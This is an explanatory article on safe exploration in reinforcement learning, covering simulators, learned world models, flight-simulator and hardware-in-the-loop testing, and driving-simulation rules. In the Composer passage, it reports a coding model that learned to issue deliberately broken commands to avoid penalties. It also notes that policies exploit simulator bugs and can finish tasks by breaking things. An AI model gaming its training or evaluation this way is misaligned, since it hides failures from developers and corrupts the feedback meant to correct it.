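# Dangerous exploration in simulators and learned world models instead of the real world

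## Why dangerous trial and error is moved into simulation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and seeing how well they work. It suits problems where people can judge behavior more easily than they can specify it, such as playing Go or walking on four legs. The agent has to make mistakes to learn. A mistake in a board game only loses the game, but a mistake in a car or a power grid can cause irreversible harm, such as a death or a destroyed machine.

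The usual way to avoid dangerous mistakes in the real world is to let the agent make them in a computer simulation first. Engineers rarely train agents for high-stakes systems in the place where they will use them, according to *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026). They use simulation because a simulated crash hurts nobody and because simulated experience often comes orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than real experience. Simulation clearly avoids real crashes during training, but it is much less clear how many of them it prevents for good and how many it only postpones until deployment.

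### A robot beside a cliff

*Cliff Walking*, a small standard exercise in the Gymnasium software library of practice tasks, illustrates most of the vocabulary. A robot on a grid of four rows and twelve columns starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff.

Each square the robot can stand on is a *state*, and in each state it has four *actions* (up, right, down and left). After every action the program returns a number called the *reward*. An ordinary move earns −1, and a step over the cliff earns −100 and sends the robot back to the start. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action from what it observes. Here it could be as simple as a table with one arrow for each square. A *rollout* is one run of a policy through the grid, and the robot's task is to find the policy whose rollouts collect the most reward.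 The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 moves, while a route one row farther back takes 15.

Most learners also give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . The weights add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the *effective horizon*, roughly measures how many steps ahead the learner takes consequences into account. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The choice of γ matters for safety because a fall 20 steps ahead, with its penalty of 100, counts as about 82 points if γ is 0.99 but only about 12 if γ is 0.9.

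Another problem with the penalty is that the robot can make up for a fall with points saved on other crossings. In one variant of the exercise, the ground is slippery and the robot sometimes slides sideways. The edge route saves two points per crossing and a fall loses 100, so, ignoring discounting, the edge route is the better policy as long as the robot falls less than about once in 50 crossings. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments of the same name, describes the same problem with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, so reckless driving is profitable if the pay is high enough.

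One remedy is to take safety out of the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to do this. The designer defines a separate *safety cost*, a number assigned to each unsafe event, and a *budget* that the expected total cost must not exceed. The agent looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected reward J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ ℓ, where J_C is the expected total cost and ℓ is the budget. The car's designer picks an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing the right penalty, and the training procedure raises the penalty until the car meets that rate.

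A cost budget still permits some accidents. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) adopts a usual Safety Gym setting, which allows an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so single episodes can go well over that. This is reasonable when the cost stands for a small robot bumping into clutter. Ray and colleagues note that a designer can set a stricter limit by capping the probability of a large total cost, or the average cost over the worst few percent of outcomes. For the cliff, one would want a tiny limit, say one fall in 1,000 crossings. Confirming that rate with about 95% confidence would take around 3,000 crossings without a fall, and nobody would run that test on a real cliff with a policy they did not already trust.

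### Falling in order to learn not to fall

At the start of training, the agent has no information about the grid. If it begins by valuing every action at zero, it values a step toward the goal and a step over the edge equally, and it can learn which is better only by trying them. Trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them is called *exploration*. Some common methods explore by occasionally choosing a random action, others by treating every untried action as promising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither approach tries to avoid danger.

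On the cliff grid, eleven moves lead over the edge, one down from each of the ten squares above the cliff and one right from the starting square. An agent that stores a separate estimate for each square and action learns nothing about one of these moves from trying another, so it must fall at least eleven times to learn about all of them.

Q-learning, a classic algorithm, keeps falling off the cliff during training even after it finds the 13-move route along the edge, because it still makes an occasional random move. Larger problems call for a neural network instead of a table. A table keeps what it has recorded about the cliff, but a network's estimates shift with every update, and few updates involve the edge once the agent mostly stays away from it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that the standard network version of Q-learning continued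 to visit catastrophic states for as long as it was learning, even on toy problems.

An algorithm with no outside help cannot learn which actions are disastrous without risking disaster, however clever it is. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent faces two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has observed nothing that distinguishes them. If it refuses to try unknown actions, it may miss the high reward, and if it tries them, it may be stuck with the low reward.

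A little prior knowledge is sometimes enough to prevent dangerous errors when an agent learns in the real world. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, describes a Google project that trained a four-legged robot on real ground. Whenever the robot's height or tilt came close to a fall, a separate recovery policy took over, and an approximate model of the robot's motion determined when the learner could have control back. The robot learned two gaits without falling. It fell four times on a harder task, balancing on two legs, for which the team had already trained the policy in simulation. So an agent can learn without falling if engineers can specify in advance when it is about to fall. Amodei and colleagues accept that this kind of safeguard can work for their own example, a robot helicopter with a built-in rule to climb when it gets too close to the ground.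 They worry about systems that can fail in too many ways to list, such as an agent that runs a power grid.

### The reset

A fall in Cliff Walking is harmless because the program moves the robot back to the start. It can do this perfectly by restoring the starting state from memory, with the robot intact and the ground undisturbed. The fall changes only the agent's estimates, as the designer intends.

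Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Leave no Trace* that most reinforcement learning algorithms assume each attempt begins from a fresh starting state. With a physical robot, this often means that a person has to put everything back and repair anything that has broken. To reduce the need for these resets, they trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting state, and blocked any action from which that policy was unlikely to succeed. In one test, a simulated running robot could go off a cliff and would stay at the bottom until somebody reset it. Their method cut these resets by an order of magnitude. Some remained because the second policy is unreliable early in training and can miss a dangerous state. Each remaining reset takes some computing time in a simulator, but the same fall from a real cliff would wreck the robot.

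Nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can make up for any error later, according to Plaut and colleagues. Some definitions of success compare the agent only with what was still possible after its own mistakes. Under these definitions, an agent stuck where every action is equally bad does perfectly well. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats the reset as a mechanism to "forgive" mistakes while a controller is under development, and notes that the finished policy has no such mechanism in deployment.

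During training, a simulator can be reset after failures that would be irreversible in the real world. A robot can therefore fall off a simulated cliff many times and use what it learns to estimate the danger of a real one. Whether those estimates keep it from falling depends on whether the real edge is where the simulated one was and the real ground behaves the same way. Tangri and Calliess describe the risk in terms of the safety budget, which a policy can stay within in simulation but exceed in production. The term *sim-to-real gap* refers both to the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality and to the mismatch that causes it.

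### Written worlds and learned worlds

There are two ways to build the substitute world. Here, a *simulator* is a program that people write from known equations and rules to compute what happens after each action. Cliff Walking is a very simple example. A simulator for a real robot is the same kind of program, with equations for gravity, contact and motors.

A *world model* also predicts what happens after each action, but a learning algorithm produces it from many recorded examples of a situation, an action and what followed. An agent can then practice on the model's predictions, which researchers call training by imagination. The recorded world need not be physical. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on human conversations to write the user's next message, then let another agent practice on this artificial user. They call the model a user simulator,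 but it is a world model by the definition above.

A programmer can write a cliff into a simulator even if no robot has ever gone over it. A learned world model has to learn about the cliff from recorded data, and if no recorded robot went over the edge, the model's prediction for that step is a guess based on what happened elsewhere. Learned models have the advantage where nobody knows what equations to write, as with human conversation.

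### The proposal and its limits

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the general strategy as "simulated exploration". They wrote that the more of its exploration an agent does in simulation, the less opportunity there is for catastrophe. Some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, they added, because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations, but an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in reality. They left open how systems that keep learning after deployment can safely make incremental policy updates using simulated rollouts that misrepresent the policy's consequences to some degree.

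Three years later, Ray and two colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who was by then at OpenAI, predicted that developers would move from simulation toward training directly in the real world for very complex systems and for problems centered on the interaction of people and AI, because useful simulators for these would be hard to build. This was their main reason for calling safe exploration a critical research topic.

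Simulation has remained the norm for robots and other machines, but people have proved harder to simulate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, attributes this to users being unpredictable, acting on their own preferences and leaving much of what they want unsaid. Phan and colleagues measured how much this matters by running one fixed agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, through a benchmark in which it uses software tools on a user's behalf. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4 to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial language models played the user. Testing only with simulated users would therefore have predicted about half as many failures as occurred with real ones.

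As Ray and colleagues foresaw, the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model partly on the reactions of live users, although most of the training still happens in simulated coding environments. It can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on live users exposes them to the model's mistakes. At one point Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded such cases instead of penalizing them. The developers could correct this annoyance in a later version, but a surgical robot that learned on live patients could cause harm that no later version would repair. Phan and colleagues instead improved the simulated user. Models trained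 specifically to imitate users stayed within 10.3 percentage points of the real success rate, while every off-the-shelf model missed by at least 14.9. Even the smaller error is large for an agent whose failures nobody can undo.

Training in a simulator or learned model avoids harm during training, but the robot can still cause harm at deployment in four ways. The simulated dynamics can be wrong, so that the robot slides on real gravel where the simulated ground held it. The policy can exploit an error in the model, for instance by taking a shortcut across a corner of the cliff that a bug has made solid. The simulator can omit a hazard. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) reports that most robot simulators omit damage, so a robot can complete its task there by breaking things. Finally, the robot can meet a situation unlike any it trained on, which Plaut and colleagues consider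 inevitable for any sufficiently general agent.

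## Flight simulators and hardware-in-the-loop testing

Aviation moved dangerous practice into simulators long before anyone trained a robot in one. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures and other emergencies on the ground because rehearsing them in the air has killed crews. Regulators specify in detail how closely a simulator must match the airplane, and accident investigators have recorded what happened when the match was poor. Aerospace engineers also connect automatic controllers to simulated machines to find faults before the first flight.

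### From supplement to substitute

Edwin Link, whose family made organs and player pianos, finished the first successful flight trainer in 1929. Organ bellows tilted and turned a small cockpit as the student moved the controls, so the student could learn to fly by instruments alone. The US Army showed little interest until 1934, when its pilots took over delivering air mail in all weather and twelve died within 78 days. It then bought six trainers. During the Second World War, Link's company built more than 10,000.

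For decades, simulator time could supplement training in a real airplane but not fully replace it. In 1980, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing airlines to do up to 100% of the required training, testing and checking in a simulator, depending on how good the simulator is, according to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). An experienced pilot can therefore make a first flight in a new type of airliner with passengers aboard, supervised by a captain.

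### How a simulator qualifies

A modern full flight simulator is a replica cockpit on a moving platform. Its computer solves the airplane's equations of motion 50 or 60 times a second, using a model of how air pushes on the airplane at different speeds and angles. To check that model, the operator needs recordings from a real airplane, usually made during the manufacturer's flight tests. The operator feeds the recorded control movements into the simulator and compares its response with the airplane's recorded response.

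Each comparison has a tolerance, such as three knots for stall speed under US rules. The standards that the FAA adopted in 2016 also limit delays, requiring instruments and motion to respond to the controls within 100 milliseconds and the outside view within 120. Experienced pilots also fly the simulator and judge whether it handles like the airplane. Operators repeat some of the tests during the year because a simulator can drift after it passes.

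Regulators then assign the simulator a level. In the US, full flight simulators are rated from A to D. Level A requires motion in three degrees of freedom, while level D requires all six, plus realistic sounds and vibrations. A higher level lets the operator count more kinds of training done in the simulator.

These tests cover particular combinations of speed, height, weight and maneuver. A simulator's *validated envelope* is the range of conditions in which people have checked it against measurements of the real system. For training in extreme maneuvers, engineers chart this envelope by the vertical and sideways angles at which air meets the airplane. Flight tests support the middle of the chart, wind-tunnel measurements and analysis support a band around it, and beyond that the model extrapolates. The simulator's equations produce an answer for any input, so it flies just as smoothly in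 the extrapolated region, and a pilot cannot feel where the measurements end.

### How much flying a simulator hour saves

Training researchers measure a simulator's value with the *transfer effectiveness ratio*, the number of flight hours saved per simulator hour:

(F₀ − F₁) / S

F₀ is the number of flight hours students need to reach a set standard without the simulator, F₁ is the number they need after simulator training, and S is the number of simulator hours. If a control group needs 10 flight hours and a group with 8 simulator hours needs 6, the simulator has saved 4 flight hours, and the ratio is 4/8 = 0.5.

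The ratio normally falls as simulator time increases. If another 8 simulator hours reduced the flying needed from 6 hours to 5, those extra hours would have a ratio of 1/8, and the ratio for all 16 would be about 0.31. On cost alone, the extra hours would make sense only if a flight hour cost more than eight times as much as a simulator hour. For a dangerous exercise such as an engine failure on takeoff, the simulator can be justified even at a low ratio, because each flight hour saved reduces the pilot's exposure to real risk.

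A ratio can also be negative. If the simulator group needed 11 flight hours, the ratio would be −1/8, and the students would have been better off without the simulator. Instructors call this *negative training*, meaning practice that teaches a habit that is harmful in the real airplane. It is easy to miss in an average, because a group may learn landings quickly and earn a good ratio while also picking up one bad response to a rare emergency that the final test doesn't cover.

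### A harmful habit from a simulator

In November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, flew through the turbulent wake of a larger jet shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the left and right rudder pedals hard in alternation until the force of the air tore off the tail fin. All 260 people aboard and five on the ground died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its 2004 accident report, attributed the crash to these unnecessary rudder movements. It listed the sensitive design of the rudder controls and elements of the airline's training program as contributing factors. In one simulator exercise, a wake encounter rolled the airplane into a very steep bank, and the simulator temporarily reduced the effect of the pilot's controls to ensure that this happened. The investigators concluded that the exercise could have given the first officer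 an exaggerated idea of what a wake does to a large airliner and encouraged aggressive recoveries. He could also have learned control movements that would produce a very different response in flight.

The simulator had probably passed its qualification tests, but those tests cover the unmodified airplane model, and the instructors' scenario changed that model to make the exercise harder. The simulator also computed how the airplane moved but not whether its fin would break, so a pilot could stamp on the pedals without consequence. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would face the same problems if its designers exaggerated a hazard to make it cautious or gave it a simulated machine that could not break.

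### Stalls beyond the validated envelope

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In February 2009, the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 responded to a stall warning near Buffalo, New York, by pulling the nose up, and the plane crashed, killing 50 people.

Simulators of the time could do little to teach recovery from a full stall. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016), the existing tests mostly checked the speed at which a stall occurred and did little to check how the airplane handled after the stall warning. The FAA concluded that poor simulator fidelity, or a simulator's inability to support certain training, may have contributed to several accidents, including Colgan 3407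 and American 587.

Congress required training in full stalls in 2010, and the FAA added the requirement to its training rules in 2013. Many existing simulators might not have represented the airplane well enough for this training, so a 2016 rule expanded what simulators had to model. A simulator used for full-stall training must now cover angles of attack at least 10 degrees beyond the stall.

CAE, a large simulator manufacturer, wanted exceptions to the 10-degree requirement, arguing that a correct recovery reduces the angle immediately. The NTSB replied that an overshoot of about 10 degrees was typical of the accidents and incidents it had investigated, and that Colgan 3407 had gone 13 degrees past the stall. The airplane stalled at about 14 degrees. At about 17.5 degrees, a stick pusher activated, pushing the control column forward to lower the nose. The captain repeatedly pulled against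 it, and the angle peaked at about 27 degrees, about 30 seconds after his first mistake.

The FAA kept the 10-degree minimum for everyone. It noted that the Colgan aircraft reached its peak angle of attack only after several wrong inputs, and that this peak was 10 degrees past the angle at which the pusher activated, when the pilot should have recognized the stall. It also cited an unpublished simulator study, done with NASA, in which 10 degrees appeared to be enough for most overshoots during recovery.

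CAE and the NTSB were in effect disagreeing about how badly a student might behave. A simulator needs to be accurate only slightly past the stall if pilots recover promptly, but much further if they fight the stick pusher. A reinforcement learner starts out worse than any pilot, since it may move the controls at random, so it needs a simulator that is accurate over an even wider range. Otherwise, much of what it learns about disasters will come from the simulator's extrapolation.

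Measurements are also hardest to get in the most dangerous conditions. For some older simulators, nobody may have recorded how the real airplane stalls in a turn or at cruising altitude. The FAA therefore dropped its proposal to require that existing simulators be checked against measured data for those stalls. The operator still has to model them, but a pilot with relevant experience judges the result instead. If no suitable pilot exists, the FAA can make an exception.

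The FAA notes that the airlines' international association had recommended modeling the extra 10 degrees since 1986. Existing simulators did not have to meet the new standard for stall training until March 2019, ten years after the Colgan crash. The FAA put the cost of the modifications for the new training at $72.7 million.

### The 737 MAX simulators

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down. In May 2019, Boeing acknowledged that the software it had supplied for MAX simulators could not reproduce some flight conditions, and said it had corrected the software. The New York Times reported that the simulators understated how hard it was at high speed to turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail. The crew of the second airplane had tried to use that wheel.

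The flaw does not explain the crashes, because regulators had not required pilots who already flew the older 737 to train in a MAX simulator, and many had taken only a short computer course. But a crew that rehearsed the emergency in one of these simulators could have come away believing that the wheel would save them. Because simulator operators depend on the manufacturer for much of their data and software, one such error can affect every simulator of the same aircraft type.

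### Hardware-in-the-loop testing

Flight simulators put a real pilot in a simulated airplane. *Hardware-in-the-loop testing* does the same with a machine's automatic controller, such as the computer that works a car's brakes or steers a rocket. Engineers connect the real controller hardware to a simulation of the machine and its surroundings that runs in real time.

1. Engineers load the final software onto the real controller and connect its inputs and outputs to a simulation computer instead of the machine.
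2. The simulation computer calculates what the machine's sensors would measure and sends the controller matching electrical signals.
3. The controller responds as it would in service, for example by ordering a valve to open.
4. The simulation computer reads this command, calculates what the machine does over the next small step of time, perhaps a thousandth of a second, and sends new sensor signals. The cycle then repeats.
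5. Engineers inject faults. They disconnect a sensor, freeze its reading, delay a message or cut the power, and check whether the controller still keeps the machine safe.

The simulation has to run in real time. If it needs two milliseconds to calculate one millisecond of motion, the controller receives its signals late and may fail for a reason unrelated to the real machine. The engineers then need a faster computer or a simpler model, which may be less accurate.

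The United Nations regulation on driver assistance, published in the European Union's EUR-Lex database, divides such testing into several stages. Developers first run an early version of the control algorithm against a model, then nearly finished software on an ordinary computer, then the real hardware, and finally a whole vehicle that moves on a track or test bench while a computer simulates traffic. Each stage can reveal errors that the previous one could not. Tests on an ordinary computer may not reveal that the car's own processor is too slow, and a bench test of the processor will not show how the suspension affects the camera.

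The regulation also separates closed-loop from open-loop tests. In an open-loop test, engineers play a recorded drive to the controller and see what it would have done, but the recorded traffic does not react. If the controller brakes too late, the next image still shows what the original driver saw. Engineers can see where the controller's mistakes lead only in a closed-loop test, where its actions affect what happens next.

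### Two flights that became the first full test

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, destroying the four scientific satellites it carried. The inquiry board traced the failure to a navigation unit that engineers had reused from the smaller Ariane 4. Its software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 4 had never exceeded this limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The conversion failed, and both the main unit and its identical backup shut down. The flight computer then interpreted an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side.

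The Ariane 5 project ran closed-loop tests of the flight control system, but with simulated navigation units in place of real ones. The engineers considered the real units already qualified, but the tests those units had passed did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. The simulated units lacked the number format that overflowed in the real ones, so the closed-loop tests could not reveal the defect that caused the failure. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure on a computer by running the unit's software with the rocket's actual trajectory. The board concluded that a suitable test before the flight would have exposed it.

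Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, had a similar problem on its first orbital flight in December 2019, with nobody aboard. It had read the wrong time from its launch rocket, so its clock was off by about 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, the capsule acted as if it were in a later phase of the mission and wasted so much fuel that it could not reach the station. While it was in orbit, engineers searched the software for other errors and found one that could have made a discarded section hit the capsule before reentry. They fixed it in time, and the capsule landed safely.

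Boeing had tested the mission in segments, and the test with the rocket ended when the capsule separated. Boeing's program manager later said the test would have revealed the clock error if it had continued through the next engine burn. NASA and Boeing's joint review produced 80 recommendations, including an end-to-end test before each flight with as much real flight hardware as possible. Boeing repeated the uncrewed flight in 2022.

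Both teams could have found the errors on the ground, without new physics or a more accurate simulator, if they had connected the right parts and let the test run long enough. They had assumed that parts which passed separately would work together. Training a policy on a simplified model of its own sensors and computer can lead to the same mistake, and a hardware-in-the-loop test can catch it before a real machine is at risk. Errors in the simulated machine can still make the test results wrong.

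### How far the comparison with pilots goes

Aviation's record is encouraging, since airline crews make many fatal mistakes in simulators and very few in the air. But pilots already know how to fly when they enter a simulator, and they have lived in a world with gravity, wind and breakable objects. Simulator training adds to this knowledge, and pilots can ignore much of what looks wrong. An agent trained only in simulation has no other experience it can use to correct for the simulator's errors.

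Pilots also encounter only a small part of a simulator's behavior, because they spend limited hours there, mostly on maneuvers that an instructor has chosen and a regulator has checked. A learning algorithm may run for billions of simulated steps, and it favors the states that earn the most reward, including ones that no pilot would enter and no regulator tested. Its training therefore works as an automated search for the simulator's flaws, so passing every test for pilot training is weaker evidence that a simulator is safe for training an agent than that it is safe for training a pilot.

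Even so, agents trained in simulation have flown a real fighter. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest entirely in simulation, and the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. In December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force began flying learned agents in the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that experimental software could control it. The test team reported no major problems on the first flights but found some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet of it.

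Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the agent off, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. Over the whole series of 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights show that simulated training can carry over to a fast aircraft that leaves little room for error, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the agent would fail. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 without a takeover, a true rate of one takeover in eight flights would still be plausible. The safety pilots also made exploration beyond the simulator acceptable because they could stop a mistake before it became irreversible, so agents that work without a safety pilot need another safeguard.

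### Rules for trusting a driving simulator

Regulators now have to decide when to trust simulations of cars, which learned systems increasingly drive. The driver-assistance regulation on EUR-Lex has an annex on this question. The annex covers systems that a human driver supervises, and most of it is recommendations. Under the annex, a manufacturer should establish what its simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, whether the staff know how to use them, and whether they suit the particular test.

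The manufacturer chooses in advance what to compare, such as the moment when the car begins to brake, and how much difference is acceptable. It then runs the same scenarios virtually and physically. It should also vary the simulator's inputs to find out which matter most and which combinations produce unrealistic behavior. An independent assessor may ask for repeat tests if the virtual and physical results do not agree.

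The annex also asks for an estimate of the remaining uncertainty and for safety margins to match. Suppose a simulated car stops two meters short of a pedestrian. The result is reassuring if the simulator's stopping distances can be wrong by half a meter, but if they can be wrong by three, the real car might hit the pedestrian, and the test should not count as a pass.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves without supervision. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. They must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and keep monitoring the cars after deployment. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human.

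The rules exist in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US road safety agency NHTSA noted that countries under the treaty for the second version are expected to begin adopting all or part of the text, but can decline if they explain why.

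Both versions differ from the FAA's list of tolerances. Meeting records in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, describe drafts that rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its "safety case", a documented argument that the car is safe. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London, who works for the driving-simulation vendor rFpro, writes that the draft set no minimum level of simulation fidelity and asked for quality in proportion to the risk. London suggests that the drafters avoided a fixed accuracy threshold because simulation quality is hard to measure.

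This flexibility is understandable because a driving simulator has to represent streets, weather and other people, while an airplane type has one set of flight characteristics to measure. But the flexibility leaves more to the judgment of manufacturers and assessors, who have no equivalent of the three-knot tolerance. The UN groups are now considering virtual tests as an optional replacement for physical ones in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they have not yet decided what levels of credibility to require or how to handle uncertainties and safety margins.

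## What a physics simulator computes and how it is fitted to a real machine

A robot simulator repeats one short calculation hundreds or thousands of times per simulated second. It takes the positions and speeds of the robot's parts and the policy's latest action, and computes where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later. The laws of motion in this calculation are very accurate, but the models of contact, motors and delay are much rougher. Engineers improve these models by comparing the simulator with recordings of the real machine.

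### One time step

When a simulated humanoid robot is about to put a foot down, the program first adds up the forces. The policy's action is usually a target angle for each joint, which a simple formula converts into a motor torque. The program adds gravity and computes the acceleration from Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration. A matrix replaces the single mass because moving one joint also pulls on the others.

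Contact comes next. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives three conditions for rigid contact, where φ is the gap between foot and floor and λ is the force with which the floor pushes up:

φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, λφ = 0

A robot's foot cannot pass through the floor, and the floor can push on the foot but not pull it, and only when the two are touching. If the foot is already resting on the floor, the program calculates the force that just stops it from accelerating downward. For a 50-kilogram robot standing still, that is about 490 newtons, the robot's weight. When several parts of the robot touch something, each force affects the others, so the program solves for all of them together.

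A foot's landing is harder to compute, because a perfectly rigid floor would stop the foot instantly. Some simulators calculate this sudden change of speed separately. MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, instead makes contacts slightly soft, so the foot sinks in a little and the floor pushes back like a damped spring. Friction adds a sideways force, which most simulators limit to μλ, where μ measures how well the two surfaces grip and λ is the force pressing them together.

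The program then moves time forward by a small step h:

v_new = v + h·a
x_new = x + h·v_new

If h is too large, the simulator can detect contacts late or miss them. A foot one centimeter above the floor and moving down at 2 meters per second travels 4 millimeters in a step of 0.002 seconds. In a step of 0.01 seconds it travels 2 centimeters and ends up inside the floor before the program has computed any contact. A fast object can pass through a thin wall, and policies learn to use such bugs.

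Finally, the program computes what the robot's sensors would read, adds noise, and calculates the reward. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, reward a humanoid for following a commanded speed and staying upright, and penalize jerky actions and crossed feet. They end the run as soon as any part other than a foot touches the ground, so the simulator doesn't have to compute the damage from a fall.

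### Where the errors are, and which are dangerous

Real grip depends on dust, water and wear, but the simulator represents it with a single friction coefficient, μ. If a turn requires a sideways force of half the robot's weight, the foot holds when μ is 0.6 and slips when it is 0.4. A policy trained only with μ at 0.6 doesn't learn to slow down on a floor where it is 0.4.

Electric motors usually deliver less torque the faster they turn. Lee warns that a simulator that assumes full torque at every speed can teach a policy to request motions the motors cannot produce. This error may hardly show in a slow walk, but it matters when the robot stumbles and has to swing a leg forward quickly to catch itself.

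Delay is easy to overlook because many simulators pause while the policy computes its action, whereas a real robot keeps moving. Lee puts the interval between decisions at 20 to 100 milliseconds for a policy that runs 10 to 50 times a second, and sensing and communication add to the delay. A body with its center of mass one meter above its feet tips over like an upside-down pendulum, so a small tilt grows by more than a third in 100 milliseconds. A correction based on the earlier sensor readings can therefore be too weak by the time the robot applies it.

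Simulators used to be largely unable to model soft materials. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes the latest version of NVIDIA's Isaac Lab training software, which can simulate cables, cloth and a strawberry squashed in a robot's grip. People are even harder to simulate, as the tests with artificial users showed. For example, a robot trained with simulated pedestrians who always step aside will learn that it does not need to brake.

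A policy can often compensate for a small, steady error, such as a slightly wrong mass, because it observes the result and adjusts. Errors that make a recovery fail are the most dangerous, since the policy may not get a second attempt.

### Thousands of robots at once

A graphics processor can run the same calculation for thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Seo and colleagues trained two kinds of humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The training included rough ground and random pushes. For dancing and other whole-body motions, they ran 16,384 simulated robots on four larger graphics processors. Even at real-time speed, one hour would give the policy almost two years of practice. According to Docca, the new version of Isaac Lab can train up to 2.5 times as fast as an earlier one on a test of skilled hand movements.

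Faster training helps with safety indirectly. Seo and colleagues describe development as a cycle in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find the simulator's errors, correct them and train again. When training took days, engineers had a strong reason to tolerate a known mismatch between the simulator and the robot. Retraining now takes minutes, so that reason is weaker, but engineers still run an imperfect policy on a real robot in each round.

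### Fitting the simulator to the machine

Engineers start with what they can measure while the robot is switched off, such as the weight and dimensions of its parts. They then put it on a stand, send test commands to each motor, and record the delay and the torque. After that, the whole robot makes gentle movements, and a program searches for the values of friction, damping and other unknowns that make the simulator reproduce the recording. If p stands for these unknowns, the program minimizes

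Σ |x_real(t) − x_sim(t, p)|²

This is *system identification*. Lee recommends checking the result over the motions and speeds that the task will require.

A simulator can closely match a real machine's motion and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose the simulated arm is 20% too heavy and its motor is 20% too strong. The errors cancel, so the arm swings exactly like the real one. When the arm picks up a load, the errors no longer cancel, and the simulated arm lifts the load more easily than the real one does. Weighing the real arm before fitting the simulator would prevent these errors.

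When no simple formula captures a motor's behavior, engineers can train a small neural network to predict its torque from recent commands and joint movements. Researchers at ETH Zurich did this in 2019 for ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors drive its joints through springs. They needed less than four minutes of recordings, made while a simple controller moved the legs.

The next correction is a *residual model*, which learns whatever error is left. If the simulator predicts f(s, a) after action a in state s, the corrected prediction is f(s, a) + g(s, a), and a learning algorithm fits g to the differences between the simulator's predictions and recordings of the real robot. The recordings must cover the motions that the policy will use, because g is only a guess elsewhere. Making these recordings can damage the robot. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA recorded a humanoid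 attempting athletic jumps for the 2025 project ASAP, motors overheated and two robots were damaged.

A robot that handles objects also needs a model of its surroundings. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that captures the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations of a task, and rebuilds them as an interactive simulation. In one check, a real robot and its simulated copy packed a box using the same fixed list of movements, and the motion of the boxes and their contents closely matched. The company reports that policies trained entirely in such simulations have run for hours on physical robots. It also notes that simple models cannot fully capture how cables, packaging and tools deform, so it varies its modeling methods by task.

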